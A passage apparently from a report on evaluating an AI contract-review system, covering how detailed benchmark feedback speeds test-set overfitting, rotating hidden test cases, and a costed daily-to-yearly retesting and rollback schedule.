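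*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that detailed feedback makes this worse. If a benchmark has one score and reports only clear new records, the number of test items it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. With enough separate criteria, the number of items can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions then requires ten times as many items instead of twice as many.

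They also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models and using the feedback to build a final entry. When the benchmarks reported task-by-task results for the leading entries, in 95% of trials the final entry ranked first on the reused items but not on fresh ones. When the benchmarks reported only record totals, this happened in 49% of trials.

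These were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, and ordinary reuse seems much less harmful. Allouah and Duchi cite a review of more than 100 machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes work in which accuracy fell on new test sets, but improvements on the original sets largely carried over to the new ones. A company that tries a few dozen prompts a year should worry more about builders reading the cases than seeing the scores.

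Still, the company's reports give a separate result for every kind of error, and such detailed feedback wears out test cases faster. The company can let builders see everything about an open practice set, but tell them only which claims the system met on the hidden set. Every three months, case writers can replace a quarter of the hidden cases. If the system catches 95% of the old errors but only 85% of new ones of the same kinds and difficulty, the old cases have probably worn out. Retired cases can move to the practice set. The anchors should stay the same so that new results can be compared with past ones.

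### A schedule for the contract system

No study establishes how often a company should retest. The intervals below are a judgement based on the example's costs, which are $30 for ten minutes of a lawyer's time and about three cents for each model call.

| When | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | B, C and D each process 20 random anchors (for D, prepared disagreements), and the betting tests update | $2 |
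| Every month | Lawyers read 100 random drafts without seeing the verdicts, and the company compares the mix of contracts with that in the last exercise | $3,000 |
| Every quarter | The whole system runs on the hidden set, including 50 new pairs | $6,000 for two lawyers to confirm the new labels, plus the writing |
| Every year | A full exercise with outside lawyers and an open-ended search | A new budget each time |
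| Before any planned change | The tests in the first table | Depends on the change |

The daily check is easy to justify because if B's detection rate slipped and 40 more errors a month reached clients, the harm would be about $2,700 a day. The monthly sample will usually contain only about four faulty drafts, too few to measure a small change in the base rate, but a jump from 4% to 10% would probably show within a month or two. The first quarterly run can include the retest of the version without D.

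After an alarm, the operators run 200 more anchors. If these confirm that B has changed, the company goes back to an earlier dated version, or has lawyers read the answers until the new version passes its component tests. It also has to recheck the answers that have already gone out, about 1,700 if the change took five days to detect. A trusted version of B can reread them, and lawyers can check those on which its verdict differs from the original one.

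The earlier version may no longer be available. Partway through Sunkavalli's study, the provider closed Sonnet 4 to the account, and it refused all 12 fixed essays used to check the models. The company should therefore run the 200-call audit on possible replacements for B while the current version still works.
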